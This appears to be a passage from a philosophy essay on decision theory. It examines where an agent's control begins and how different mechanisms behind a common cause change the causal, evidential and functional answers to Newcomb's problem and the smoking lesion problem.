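To apply the theory, we have to know what to keep the same when we imagine giving Susan other reasons. Several descriptions fit what happens in her brain when she lights a cigarette:

- She reasons in the ordinary way, and the craving is one of the things she takes into account. This process responds to the smell of gas, and the lesion lies outside it.
- She reasons under the influence of the lesion. This process responds to the gas too, but the lesion is part of it.
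- The craving gets its way. This process always ends with a cigarette, so it doesn't respond to reasons. If she smells gas and stops, a different process has taken over.

Under the theory, Susan's smoking can be an exercise of control or a failure of it, depending on which description we use. The philosopher Michael Bratman raised the problem with the case of Judith, a peaceful woman. Scientists secretly implant in her a strong but resistible urge to be violent, and she attacks a friend. Bratman thinks she is to blame, since she could have resisted. Fischer and Ravizza say she isn't even responsible, because the process wasn't hers. This requires them to distinguish the implanted process from Judith's ordinary reasoning, with which she still weighed the urge and could have rejected it.

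They admit they have no worked-out theory of how to tell one process from another. They rely on what seems natural, try to be consistent, and invite readers to check whether they have been. That may be good enough for Judith, since most people would agree that something unusual happened to her. A lesion is harder to classify, because nobody put it there, but it isn't part of a normal upbringing either.

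The condition that a process be one's own has the same gap. According to *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (2018), someone takes responsibility for processes of a certain *kind*, so we would also need to know which kind Susan had in mind when she accepted responsibility for her choices. With the boxes, we would need to know whether the brain state the predictor read is part of the process by which you choose or only an input to it. But that is close to asking where your control begins, which is what we hoped to learn from the theory.

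### Making yourself small

Daniel Dennett thinks it is a mistake to look for an exact boundary. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he warned, "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything." If you picture yourself as a tiny controller in your brain, reading reports and issuing orders, then your cravings, memories and habits all act on you from outside, and it seems that your brain makes your choices for you. In *Response to De Caro, Lavazza, Lemos, and Pereboom* (2017), he replies that of course your brain made you do it, but your brain is part of you.

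Dennett thinks that choices are spread over time as well as over the brain. One of his examples is a factory worker who handcuffs herself to safety levers that pull her hands away from a punch press. She may have made that choice weeks ago and never think about it again, but it still protects her. Similarly, a volunteer in an experiment may agree to move her left or right hand whenever she feels like it, and a scanner may detect which hand she will move before she is aware of it. For Dennett, this doesn't show that her brain decided for her, because she consciously chose to follow the instructions and left the details to her brain.

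This view complicates Slezak's idea of a predictor that works from brain recordings made a fraction of a second before the person knows what she has decided. If a decision takes time and has no exact beginning, there may be no exact answer to whether the recording shows part of the decision or something that led to it.

However, a larger self doesn't necessarily control more. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, distinguishes control from causation by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. Control in this sense is causation guided by feedback. Someone who fires a cannonball causes it to land where it does but can't steer it once it is in the air, whereas a drone pilot can see where the drone is heading and correct its course.

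A controller doesn't have to control everything about itself. Dennett argues this against philosophers who say that people lack control because causes beyond their control made them who they are. By that standard, he says, nothing would control anything. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without choosing its own setting. Susan can likewise control whether she smokes, because she can notice her hand reaching for the packet and stop, even though she doesn't control whether she has the lesion.

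The distinction between control and causation also matters in Newcomb's problem. If we agree with Dennett that the brain state the predictor read was part of you, then part of you caused the predictor to put the million in the box or leave it out. But you couldn't watch the predictor and adjust your brain in response, so the money is more like the cannonball than the drone. The factory worker doesn't watch her levers either, but she set them up to protect her hands, whereas you may not have heard of the boxes when the predictor examined you. Functional decision theorists can reply that they mean a different kind of control, which needs no feedback. They would then have to defend it directly, because it doesn't follow from the self being large.

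### A jury and its verdict

If the self isn't a tiny controller, we need another account of what holds it together. In *On Being Someone*, Ismael (2014) looks for one in how a person's parts work together. A neuroscientist who examines a brain finds neurons sending signals to each other, but no self giving orders. Ismael says this is no more surprising than failing to meet a corporation in the corridors of its headquarters.

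Ismael contrasts termite colonies with organisations such as juries. The termites seem to follow a plan, but each only responds to what is happening around it. She calls such systems *self-organizing*. A *self-governing* system brings together what its parts know, weighs their competing demands, and decides what is best for the whole, and that decision then guides the parts. Jurors may disagree, but the jury has to give a single verdict, and people can fault it for contradicting itself.

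On Ismael's account, a person's drives are like jurors, and she turns their demands into a decision by deliberating. Behaviour counts as something she does if she could take control of it by deliberating. This includes driving a familiar route while thinking about something else, but not digesting her lunch, which only her body does.

Ismael doesn't claim that this gives a sharp boundary. Deliberation may oversee someone's behaviour closely or leave most of it to habit, just as some managers want to approve everything and others only the big decisions. Exactly what contributes to a collective decision is also unclear. If voters decide an election, we might also count the people they talk to and the newspapers they read as contributing. Ismael calls this kind of vagueness "tolerable".

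She also points out that "self" can refer to the whole system or only to the point of view from which it decides. "We, the jury" seems to mean all the jurors, but when BP issues a statement, we don't usually think that every employee is speaking. Suppose a pollster interviews the jurors before they deliberate and predicts their verdict. If the jury is the group of jurors, the pollster has examined it. But if the jury is the point of view they reach together, it didn't exist yet, and the pollster has examined only what went into it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who reads your brain before you start thinking about the boxes is in the same position.

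We might or might not count Susan's craving as part of what makes her choice, but it would be odd to count whatever made the craving strong.

### From no exact line to no answer

If nothing determines exactly where control begins, someone might conclude that there is no fact about what to do in Newcomb's problem:

- What you should do depends on where your control begins.
- Nothing determines exactly where it begins.
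- Therefore, nothing determines what you should do.

Vagueness about the boundary of control affects what you should do only if moving the boundary within the vague range would change the advice. Similarly, two countries may dispute a few miles of their border while everyone agrees which country a distant city is in.

Dennett makes a similar point about a series of cases from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In the first case, other people manipulate a man called Plum into committing a murder. The manipulation decreases from case to case, until only ordinary causes determine what he does. Pereboom challenges Dennett to find a principled difference between two neighbouring cases that makes Plum responsible in one but not the other. Dennett rejects the challenge because no principled difference separates a mother from her offspring anywhere in the line from reptiles to mammals, yet mammals aren't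 reptiles. Children also become responsible gradually, even though the law has to pick a minimum age for driving.

Some cases involving predictors are also clear. If a predictor goes by where you were born, the information it uses is clearly not up to you when you choose. But if it waits until you have announced your decision and fills the box just before you reach out, most people would agree that your announcement is up to you, and you should then announce that you will take one box.

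Susan's case is also clear. Her control might begin with the movement of her hand, her decision, her deliberation or even her craving, but the lesion comes before all of these, so she should smoke. The standard Newcomb problem is just as clear for causal decision theorists, who take both boxes whether control begins with the decision or the movement. Evidential decision theorists can mostly ignore where control begins.

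The inference is stronger against people who place the boundary near whatever the predictor read, such as your habits of reasoning. Those habits are closer to your choice than your birthplace is, but not as close as an announcement. We can leave an animal halfway between a reptile and a mammal unclassified, but you have to choose when you face the boxes, since even walking away is a choice.

One could try to allow for this by treating control as a matter of degree, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and weighting the outcomes by that degree. The earlier threshold of 1/800 would then apply, so even very slight control over the prediction would be enough to favour taking one box. But by the same reasoning, Susan should abstain if the lesion were up to her to a degree above 1/800. It isn't obvious how we could rule that out, since the lesion is part of the brain she thinks with, so her case would no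 longer be clear.

It is probably a mistake to treat a degree of control as a probability. If there is a 1 in 800 chance that your choice influences the box, then it either does or doesn't, and you might find out which. But if an animal is halfway between a reptile and a mammal, there is nothing left to find out about which it is, and betting on the answer would make no sense. Until someone explains why degrees of control should be weighted like chances, this calculation gives no reason to take one box.

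Lawmakers avoid such problems by picking a line, as they do with the driving age. That works because almost any age in the right range serves the purpose. You could also decide to count your habits of reasoning as up to you, but this wouldn't put money in the box unless the predictor had foreseen your decision, and then we would have to ask whether that decision was up to you. In a true borderline case, people who base their advice on control may therefore have to accept that neither choice is wrong. This would be uncomfortable with a million dollars at stake, but it wouldn't affect the clear cases.

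### Which act, which character, which design

Another reply is that people who disagree about where control begins may be answering different questions. Someone may want to know which act to choose, which character to develop, or how to design a decision-maker, such as a robot, from scratch. Different things are open to choice in each case. MacAskill similarly rates acts and dispositions separately.

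| Question | What can vary | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which act should I choose now? | the act and its effects | take both boxes | smoke |
| Which character should I develop before anyone examines me? | habits of reasoning | become someone who takes one box | become someone who smokes if she enjoys it |
| Which design should I use? | the whole brain | build a one-boxer | leave out the lesion |

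The answers in each column are consistent with each other because they are about different things. Ismael's two uses of "self" fit this reply well. A person deciding what to do today can treat her character as given and still try to change it over the years.

The obvious objection is that if you tell someone in front of the boxes that the best act is to take both and the best character is that of a one-boxer, she still needs to know how many boxes to take. A defender can answer that she has only her act left to decide, like the hitchhiker who has already reached the city. Watson gives this answer some support when he says that people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires should move them.

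But this doesn't settle what she should do, because the first row of the table already depends on the assumption that the prediction is fixed, which functional decision theorists deny. It also wouldn't help her to ask which of her desires she wants to act on, as Frankfurt's account might suggest. If she decides that she doesn't want to be moved by the extra $1,000, she has decided to take one box, and she still needs to know whether that was the right choice.

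## Whether it matters how the common cause reaches the choice

The smoking lesion problem doesn't specify how the lesion leads people to smoke. It might give them a craving, make a certain argument more convincing to them, or move their hands whatever they decide. All three fit the earlier figures, in which half of all people have the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. As before, everyone with the lesion gets cancer, which counts as −1,000,000, and smoking is worth 1,000. Someone who knows only this and conditions on the act will abstain, because the expected value of abstaining is 799,000 higher. A causal decision theorist will smoke. But once we specify how the lesion works, what the evidential rule recommends depends on the mechanism, and functional decision theorists may have to reconsider too.

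### A lesion that causes a craving

Suppose that 17 in 18 people with the lesion crave cigarettes, compared with 1 in 18 people without it. Of those who have the craving, 95% smoke, and of those who don't, 5% smoke. The lesion makes no difference apart from the craving. Among 3,600 people, the numbers are:

| | With the lesion | Without it | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the craving and smokes | 1,615 | 95 | 94.4% |
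| Has the craving and abstains | 85 | 5 | 94.4% |
| Has no craving and smokes | 5 | 85 | 5.6% |
| Has no craving and abstains | 95 | 1,615 | 5.6% |

Of the 1,800 people with the lesion, 1,620 smoke, which is the required 90%. Until Susan notices whether she has the craving, smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Once she notices the craving, the chance that she has the lesion is 94.4% whether she smokes or not. Smoking is then worth 1,000 more than abstaining even under the evidential rule, as the tickle defence predicts.

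The defence works only if the lesion affects smoking almost entirely through the craving. Suppose that 95% of cravers with the lesion smoke but only 94.9% of cravers without it do, perhaps because the lesion makes the craving slightly stronger. Among cravers, smokers are then more likely than abstainers to have the lesion, by just over a tenth of a percentage point. With a million at stake, that difference outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so the evidential rule again favours abstaining, by about 100. Susan could restore the defence by noticing exactly how strong her craving is, but few people know their cravings that precisely.

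### A lesion that makes an argument convincing

Now suppose everyone would enjoy smoking equally, is equally afraid of cancer, and knows both the causal argument for smoking and the evidential argument for abstaining. The argument for smoking convinces 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it, and everyone acts on whichever argument convinces them.

Neal defends this version of the lesion, which affects people's decision rules, against Ahmed and Eells. He also explains how people could have discovered such a lesion. In his story, everyone at first wrongly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated and that smoking wasn't the cause. Some people smoked anyway and others abstained. Later, researchers found a real correlation. They ran a trial that made people smoke or abstain at random, and cancer was equally common in both groups. They also interviewed smokers and non-smokers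 and found no difference in their beliefs or desires. The lesion must therefore affect how people get from beliefs and desires to a choice. Neal admits that this story is implausible, but he thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual one.

Eells's objection that such a lesion couldn't affect rational people applies only to a population that makes no mistakes about decision theory. Everyone in such a population would make the same choice, so there would be no correlation to explain.

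Neal thinks you should smoke in this case too, and he offers a comparison. Suppose you notice that people who seem rational to you get cancer more often than people who seem irrational, perhaps because some gene affects both thinking and health. You would hardly expect to avoid cancer by doing something you considered irrational. This comparison is effective against someone who already believes that smoking is the rational choice. An evidential decision theorist doesn't believe this, so she wouldn't see abstaining as doing something irrational to stay healthy.

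She might instead try to extend the tickle defence by noticing which argument convinces her. If the argument for smoking does, she probably has the lesion, and if the argument for abstaining does, she probably doesn't. In either case, her choice now wouldn't make the lesion any more or less likely, so she should smoke.

But if the second half of this reasoning leads her to smoke, then an argument for smoking has convinced her after all, and she can no longer be confident that she lacks the lesion. Noticing what convinces her helps only if her conviction is settled before she chooses.

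Ahmed makes a similar point about two prisoners who think they share a way of deliberating. As Neal quotes him, a prisoner can know her beliefs, her desires and even her inclinations partway through deliberating, and her choice will still be evidence about the other's. It would stop being evidence only if she knew where her reasoning ends, and she can find that out only by deciding. Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts this for prisoners but calls a lesion that affects decision rules absurd.

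Functional decision theorists will recommend smoking if the lesion is a growth that influences Susan's reasoning from outside the circuitry she uses to weigh arguments. If the lesion is part of that circuitry, the advice is less clear, as with Salamon's "innards".

### A lesion that moves the hand

In the last version, 10% of people decide to smoke, whether they have the lesion or not. But in 8 out of 9 people with the lesion, the hand lights a cigarette regardless of what the person has decided. Of 1,800 people with the lesion, 180 decide to smoke and do. The other 1,620 decide to abstain, but 1,440 of them smoke anyway. In total, 1,620 of the 1,800 smoke, or 90%.

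Conditioning on the movement of Susan's hand still favours abstaining by 799,000. But her decision is no evidence about the lesion, because people with and without it are equally likely to decide to smoke. If she would enjoy the cigarette either way, conditioning on her decision gives:

- deciding to smoke: 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,000
- deciding to abstain: 0.5 × 8/9 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = about −499,556

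So deciding to smoke is better by about 556. The advantage is less than 1,000 because she has a 4 in 9 chance of smoking even if she decides not to.

If she decides to abstain and her hand stays still, the chance that she has the lesion falls to 10%. That would be good news, but deciding to abstain doesn't guarantee it. If her hand moves against her decision, she certainly has the lesion. Before she sees what her hand does, the average of these two chances, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is exactly one half.

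An evidential decision theorist therefore gets the sensible answer by treating the decision as the option and the movement as news. This agrees with Ahmed's earlier proposal that Susan chooses only whether to try to smoke. It also fits the principle that "ought" implies "can", since most people with this lesion can decide not to smoke but can't refrain.

In practice it may be hard to separate such an override from a decision. In the discussion below *The Smoking Lesion*, a post on the website Less Wrong, one participant imagines a lamp attached to your head that blinks without any input from your brain. When it blinks red, it makes you feel that you decided it should. Another participant says he would certainly deny that the blinking was a free decision if several conditions held:

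- The lamp takes no input from the brain.
- Someone attached it artificially, so it isn't part of the brain.
- It works within seconds, not by altering the brain slightly and letting years of thought do the rest.
- We can separate what it does from everything else going on in the brain.

If only some of these conditions held, he would find it hard to say. A lesion that makes an argument convincing does not meet most of them, since it is part of the brain, works slowly and acts through the person's own thinking. We could imagine many lesions between that one and the lesion that moves the hand. For those in the middle, it would be unclear whether Susan had decided to smoke or had only felt as if she had, and so which event an evidential decision theorist should condition on.

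### Robots that don't know what they want

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (a "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument), Demski tries to repair the smoking lesion problem so that the correlation holds even if everyone follows the evidential rule.

Half the robots in a population love smoking and value it at 10. The other half value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the robots that love smoking and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. The robots know all this, but they don't know which kind they are. Each has one component that holds its beliefs and another that uses its values to calculate which act is best, and the first can't observe the second. A robot can therefore learn what it values only from what it does, so the tickle defence doesn't apply.

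Demski supposes that the robots follow the evidential rule but very occasionally act at random. If both kinds smoked equally rarely, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's kind, so those that love it would start to smoke. If they smoked freely, smoking would be strong evidence that a robot was on the hunter's list, so they would stop. They therefore settle at a rate in between. If robots that dislike smoking smoke by accident on 1 occasion in 1,000, those that love it will smoke on 1.5 in 1,000. At that rate, a robot that smokes is 60% likely to be on the list, compared with 50% for one that doesn't. The extra 10 percentage points add an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking.

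So the robots that love smoking almost never smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Causal decision theorists would let them enjoy smoking. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the evidential robots, because they would know no less then than they do now. Demski draws on the idea that if an agent could take account of everything that influences its decision, the causal and evidential rules would agree. When it can't, causal decision theorists ignore the correlations that doing so would have removed.

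A reader replied with different payoffs. Suppose a robot that loves smoking gets 10 from it if the hunter is about to destroy it, but −90 otherwise, because smoking makes it ill later. Robots of the other kind always lose 100 by smoking. No robot cares about being destroyed. A causal robot that loves smoking thinks it has a 50% chance of being on the hunter's list, so smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and it abstains. An evidential robot that loves smoking reasons that only robots like it would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be on the list and will get 10. Since all robots that love smoking are on the list, it does better than the causal robot.

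Another reader thought the causal robot was still right, given what it knew, and compared it with a person who doesn't know whether she is good or evil. A magic sword will help her if she is good and torment her if she is evil. If most people are evil, she would be unwise to pick it up. She might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that she is good, but the robots can't observe anything like that.

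The reader who proposed the new payoffs blamed the robots' design. When a robot that loves smoking considers the possibility that it doesn't, it still uses its real values to work out how good smoking would be. This lets it act on information about itself that it doesn't officially have. Demski concedes that the design is bad and says he wants an example without this flaw. The robots show that the evidential rule can mislead an agent that lacks self-knowledge, but the reader's reply suggests that the causal rule doesn't always fix the problem.

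### Predictors that read inclinations or use categories

We can vary the predictor in the same way. Suppose it detects which choice you lean towards when you first hear of the boxes, and puts the million in the opaque box exactly when you lean towards taking one. Half of all people lean each way, and 90% of them choose as they leaned, so the predictor is right 90% of the time. If you notice your own inclination, you can work out what is in the box, and your final choice gives you no further evidence about it. So you should take both boxes under both the evidential and causal rules. This predictor corresponds to the lesion that causes a craving.

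People may have something like this in mind when they face a real experiment. Neal describes one that the psychologists Shafir and Tversky published in 1992. They asked 40 people several dozen questions, then told them that a program developed at MIT had used their answers to predict their next choice. The participants could take box B alone or boxes A and B together. Box A held 20 points, and box B held either 250 or nothing. They read that 92% of earlier participants who took only box B had found the 250 points, and 17% of those who took both had. The program did not exist. The stakes were only about a dollar, and 65% of participants took just box B.

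Ahmed suggested that they thought the program detected what caused their initial inclinations. Neal agrees that in that case taking both boxes would be right under both theories, but he sees little reason to think they believed this. If Ahmed were right, about two thirds of them would have chosen against both theories.

A predictor that uses categories, such as nationality or profession, is more like the lesion that makes an argument convincing. Everyone wants the money and has heard the same description of the boxes, so if people in different categories choose differently, they must reason differently. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups eat different food, go to different churches and have read different books. A predictor is right 80% of the time, but you don't know whether it uses church membership, library records or bowling scores.

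Neal thinks that this uncertainty tempts people to take one box. With a lesion, you can easily picture the two possibilities and see that smoking is better in both. In the town, something might have influenced both your thinking and the prediction in countless ways. Taking both boxes is better in every one, but nobody can picture them all. This might explain why many people would smoke and take one box, but it wouldn't be a reason to choose that way.

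### A predictor that simulates you

Neal argues that a predictor could never become almost perfect by sorting people into categories, because your choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or whether your pencil breaks mid-calculation. He thinks a predictor would have to scan your brain in great detail and simulate both your thoughts and the room you are in to be right 9,999 times in 10,000. Nobody can do this today, and it may be impossible in principle because quantum physics rules out perfect copies. But if we assume it can be done, he recommends taking one box on causal grounds.

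His argument assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person's thoughts would itself be conscious. The simulated person would then have the same experiences as you, so while you are deliberating, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half:

- If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000, because the opaque box has already been filled or left empty.
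- If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box.
- On average, taking one box therefore gains 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

The real participant gets the money in either case. With these stakes, the causal rule would favour one box as long as the chance that you are the simulation was above 1 in 1,001. When the predictor is nearly perfect, the evidential rule favours one box by about twice Neal's figure, because choosing one box is also evidence that the other version of you will choose it.

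If you are a simulation that will soon be switched off, you might not care what happens to the real participant. Then only the case in which you are real would matter to you, and a causal decision theorist would take both boxes. Neal finds this indifference hard to take seriously, because the real participant thinks almost exactly as you do and may well be you. He adds that if you cared only about yourself at this moment, you would have no reason to care about your future self either.

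The assumption about consciousness is harder to defend. If a simulation had no experiences, you would know that you weren't one, because you have them. Neal accepts that you should then treat the prediction as though it came from categories, and take both boxes. So whether a causal decision theorist should leave the $1,000 behind depends on whether a simulation would have experiences, not on where control begins.

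Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and predicts the majority choice. If each version of you chooses at random, the best probability of taking one box is about 99.98%. This beats always taking one box by eight cents on average, because the real participant occasionally gets the extra $1,000 while most of the simulations still choose one box. He thinks this refutes the idea that all the versions must make the same choice, and they can indeed choose differently. But he assumes that they all use the same probability, so a functional decision theorist could say that they share a decision function whose output is that probability.

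There may also be ways to predict someone accurately without simulating her. In the discussion of *The Smoking Lesion*, one participant describes a program that looks for the first 10,000 prime numbers and adds one to a counter for each one it finds. We can prove, without running the program, that the counter will reach 10,000. Someone else replies that following the proof amounts to a simple simulation of the counter. Perhaps it does, but it doesn't create a second program that could be unsure whether it is the original or the simulation.

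If a predictor could work out your choice by a similar proof, you would have no reason to think you might be a simulation. Neal's causal argument would then fail, and a causal decision theorist should take both boxes. A functional decision theorist would still take only one, because the proof depends on what your decision function returns.

### A device that reads choices or writes them

In the Alien Implant thought experiment, everyone has a small device in the brain with a dial that never moves. Everyone whose dial is in the first position smokes and dies of cancer, and everyone whose dial is in the second position does neither. Scientists have found the devices but can't tell whether they read people's choices or write them. A device that reads would have predicted its owner's choice and set the dial to match, while a device that writes would cause its owner to make the choice that matches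 the dial.

One response is that it makes no difference whether the devices read choices or write them. Smokers die and abstainers live either way, so you should abstain. An opponent can object that the two cases differ if someone persuades people to stop smoking. Fewer people would die if the devices read choices, because they would have forecast the campaign's success, but the same people would die as before if the devices write choices. The defender of abstaining answers that if the devices write choices, the campaign can persuade only people whose dials were in the second position all along.

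Both of them can be right about what would happen. Whether the device reads choices or writes them, an evidential decision theorist abstains, since abstaining is a certain sign of survival, and a causal decision theorist smokes, since the dial is already set. Only functional decision theorists need to know which it does. If it reads choices, its setting depends on the output of their decision function, so they should abstain. If it writes them, the setting came first, so they should smoke. If they are unsure, they should abstain whenever the chance that it reads choices is above 1 in 1,000, because abstaining gains 999,000 if it does and loses 1,000 if it doesn't.

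A participant in the discussion of *The Smoking Lesion* changes Newcomb's problem in the same way. The predictor decides whether to give you the million, then hides a device that subtly influences your thoughts so that you take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. You still seem to decide normally. Another participant objects that you then have nothing to decide. The first participant replies that we still have to make our choices even if the laws of physics determine all of them.

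The reply is reasonable as long as the device affects your choice through your reasoning. But the change also removes what functional decision theorists cared about in the original problem, because your reasoning now depends on the money instead of the money depending on how you reason.

### Links that are easy to break

In *Counterfactuals*, Leong looks for a different explanation. He considers a perfect predictor, and a lesion that always causes both smoking and cancer. The lesion is outside the core of the brain and affects it through hormones. When we imagine a non-smoker smoking, we usually still imagine her without the lesion, but when we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, many of us also change her brain and the prediction. Leong asks why we break the link between the lesion and smoking more readily than the link between the brain and its decision.

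His first answer is that the brain and its decision are too closely connected. It is hard to imagine a brain that settles on one box while its owner decides to take two. We could add a chip that receives the brain's output and makes the final decision, but then we would have a new problem. It is easier to imagine a lesion whose hormones never reach the brain. This contradicts the story's premise that the lesion causes smoking, but it is physically possible.

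To explain why we accept that change to the story, Leong suggests that the lesion has two purposes in it, causing cancer and causing smoking. If it loses one, it still has the other, so we feel we are discussing the same problem. The brain's purpose is to decide and the predictor's is to predict, so if either stops doing so, the problem seems broken. He concludes that what we imagine depends partly on physical facts and partly on conventions about language.

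His first answer is stronger, and it helps sort the other cases. The lesion that moves the hand resembles the added chip, so the link between the brain and the movement is easy to break. We can also easily imagine a Norwegian who reasons like an Italian. But a lesion that was part of the circuitry we use to weigh arguments would be as hard to separate from the decision as the rest of the brain.

The appeal to conventions may explain why people describe the two problems differently, but it is less convincing as a guide to action. Susan wants to know whether to smoke, and it would be strange if the answer depended on how many purposes her lesion serves in the story.

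### The same cases under each view

Neal and Demski mainly discuss the causal and evidential answers. The answers in the table's other two columns come from applying each view's own rule to the case. For the view that a deliberating agent treats her choice as uncaused, the answers follow Spohn's earlier principle, but he later recommended taking only one box when the prediction is an effect of the decision.

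| Case | Control begins with the act | Choice treated as uncaused | Only evidence counts | Control over the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion causes a craving, which she notices | smoke | smoke | smoke | smoke |
| Lesion makes an argument convincing | smoke | smoke | abstain, unless her conviction is already settled | smoke, if the lesion is separate from her reasoning |
| Lesion moves the hand | decide to smoke | decide to smoke | decide to smoke | decide to smoke |
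| Robot that unknowingly loves smoking | smoke | smoke | almost never smoke | smoke |
| Predictor reads an inclination, which you notice | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes, unless your inclination came from the same reasoning |
| Predictor uses categories you know little about | both boxes | both boxes | one box | both boxes |
| Predictor runs a conscious simulation | one box | one box | one box | one box |
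| Predictor proves what you will choose | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Implant reads choices | smoke | smoke | abstain | abstain |
| Implant writes choices | smoke | smoke | abstain | smoke |

Differences between rows come from facts about the mechanism, including what the person knows about it. Two views that disagree within a row accept the same facts but disagree about what the person controls or, for evidential decision theorists, about whether control matters at all.

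Experiments could establish many of the facts about the mechanism. Researchers could pick people at random early in life and teach them the arguments for abstaining and for taking one box. With any of the three lesions, this teaching wouldn't change how many people got cancer. If the implants read choices, cancer would become rarer among people whom the teaching persuaded to abstain. If the implants wrote choices, the cancer rate would stay the same, because the teaching couldn't persuade anyone whose dial was in the first position. A predictor that simulated people would fill more boxes for those who had been taught, but a predictor that looked only at where they were born would not.

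But such an experiment wouldn't show what you should do once the boxes are in front of you. A causal decision theorist can accept every result, since the lessons came before the prediction and helped cause it. She will recommend the lessons to children and still take both boxes herself.

A test for the common cause would give the person the missing information directly. The philosopher John Pollock, whom Neal discusses, imagines that a gene makes people take one box or two and that the predictor bases the prediction on that gene. You can pay $500 to find out which variant you have. Pollock thinks you should take both boxes whatever the result, so you shouldn't pay for the test. Neal agrees, and says the same about a test for the lesion that affects decision rules. Neal thinks an evidential decision theorist would pay for that test and then smoke regardless of the result, which he calls clearly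 irrational.

Whether she would pay for the test depends on whether paying is evidence about the lesion. If people who pay are as unlikely to have the lesion as people who abstain, taking the test and then smoking is worth 0.1 × (−999,000) + 0.9 × 1,000 = −99,000, minus the fee. Abstaining without a test is worth −100,000, so she should pay anything up to 1,000, even though the result won't affect what she does afterwards. But if paying is not evidence either way, her chance of having the lesion is one half, and the test followed by smoking is worth only −499,000. She would then refuse the test even if it were free, although the result would change her mind.

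Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test. Her act is a sign of whether she has the lesion only before the test, so she can rationally plan to act differently afterwards. This reply is consistent, though it will seem strange to anyone who thinks she should want to know the facts before choosing.

After the test, causal and evidential decision theorists now agree that Susan should smoke, and that someone who knows what is in the opaque box should take both boxes. Functional decision theorists agree about Susan. But if the predictor modelled how they would respond to seeing the million, they will leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see it. Learning more about the boxes or the predictor would not settle this disagreement.
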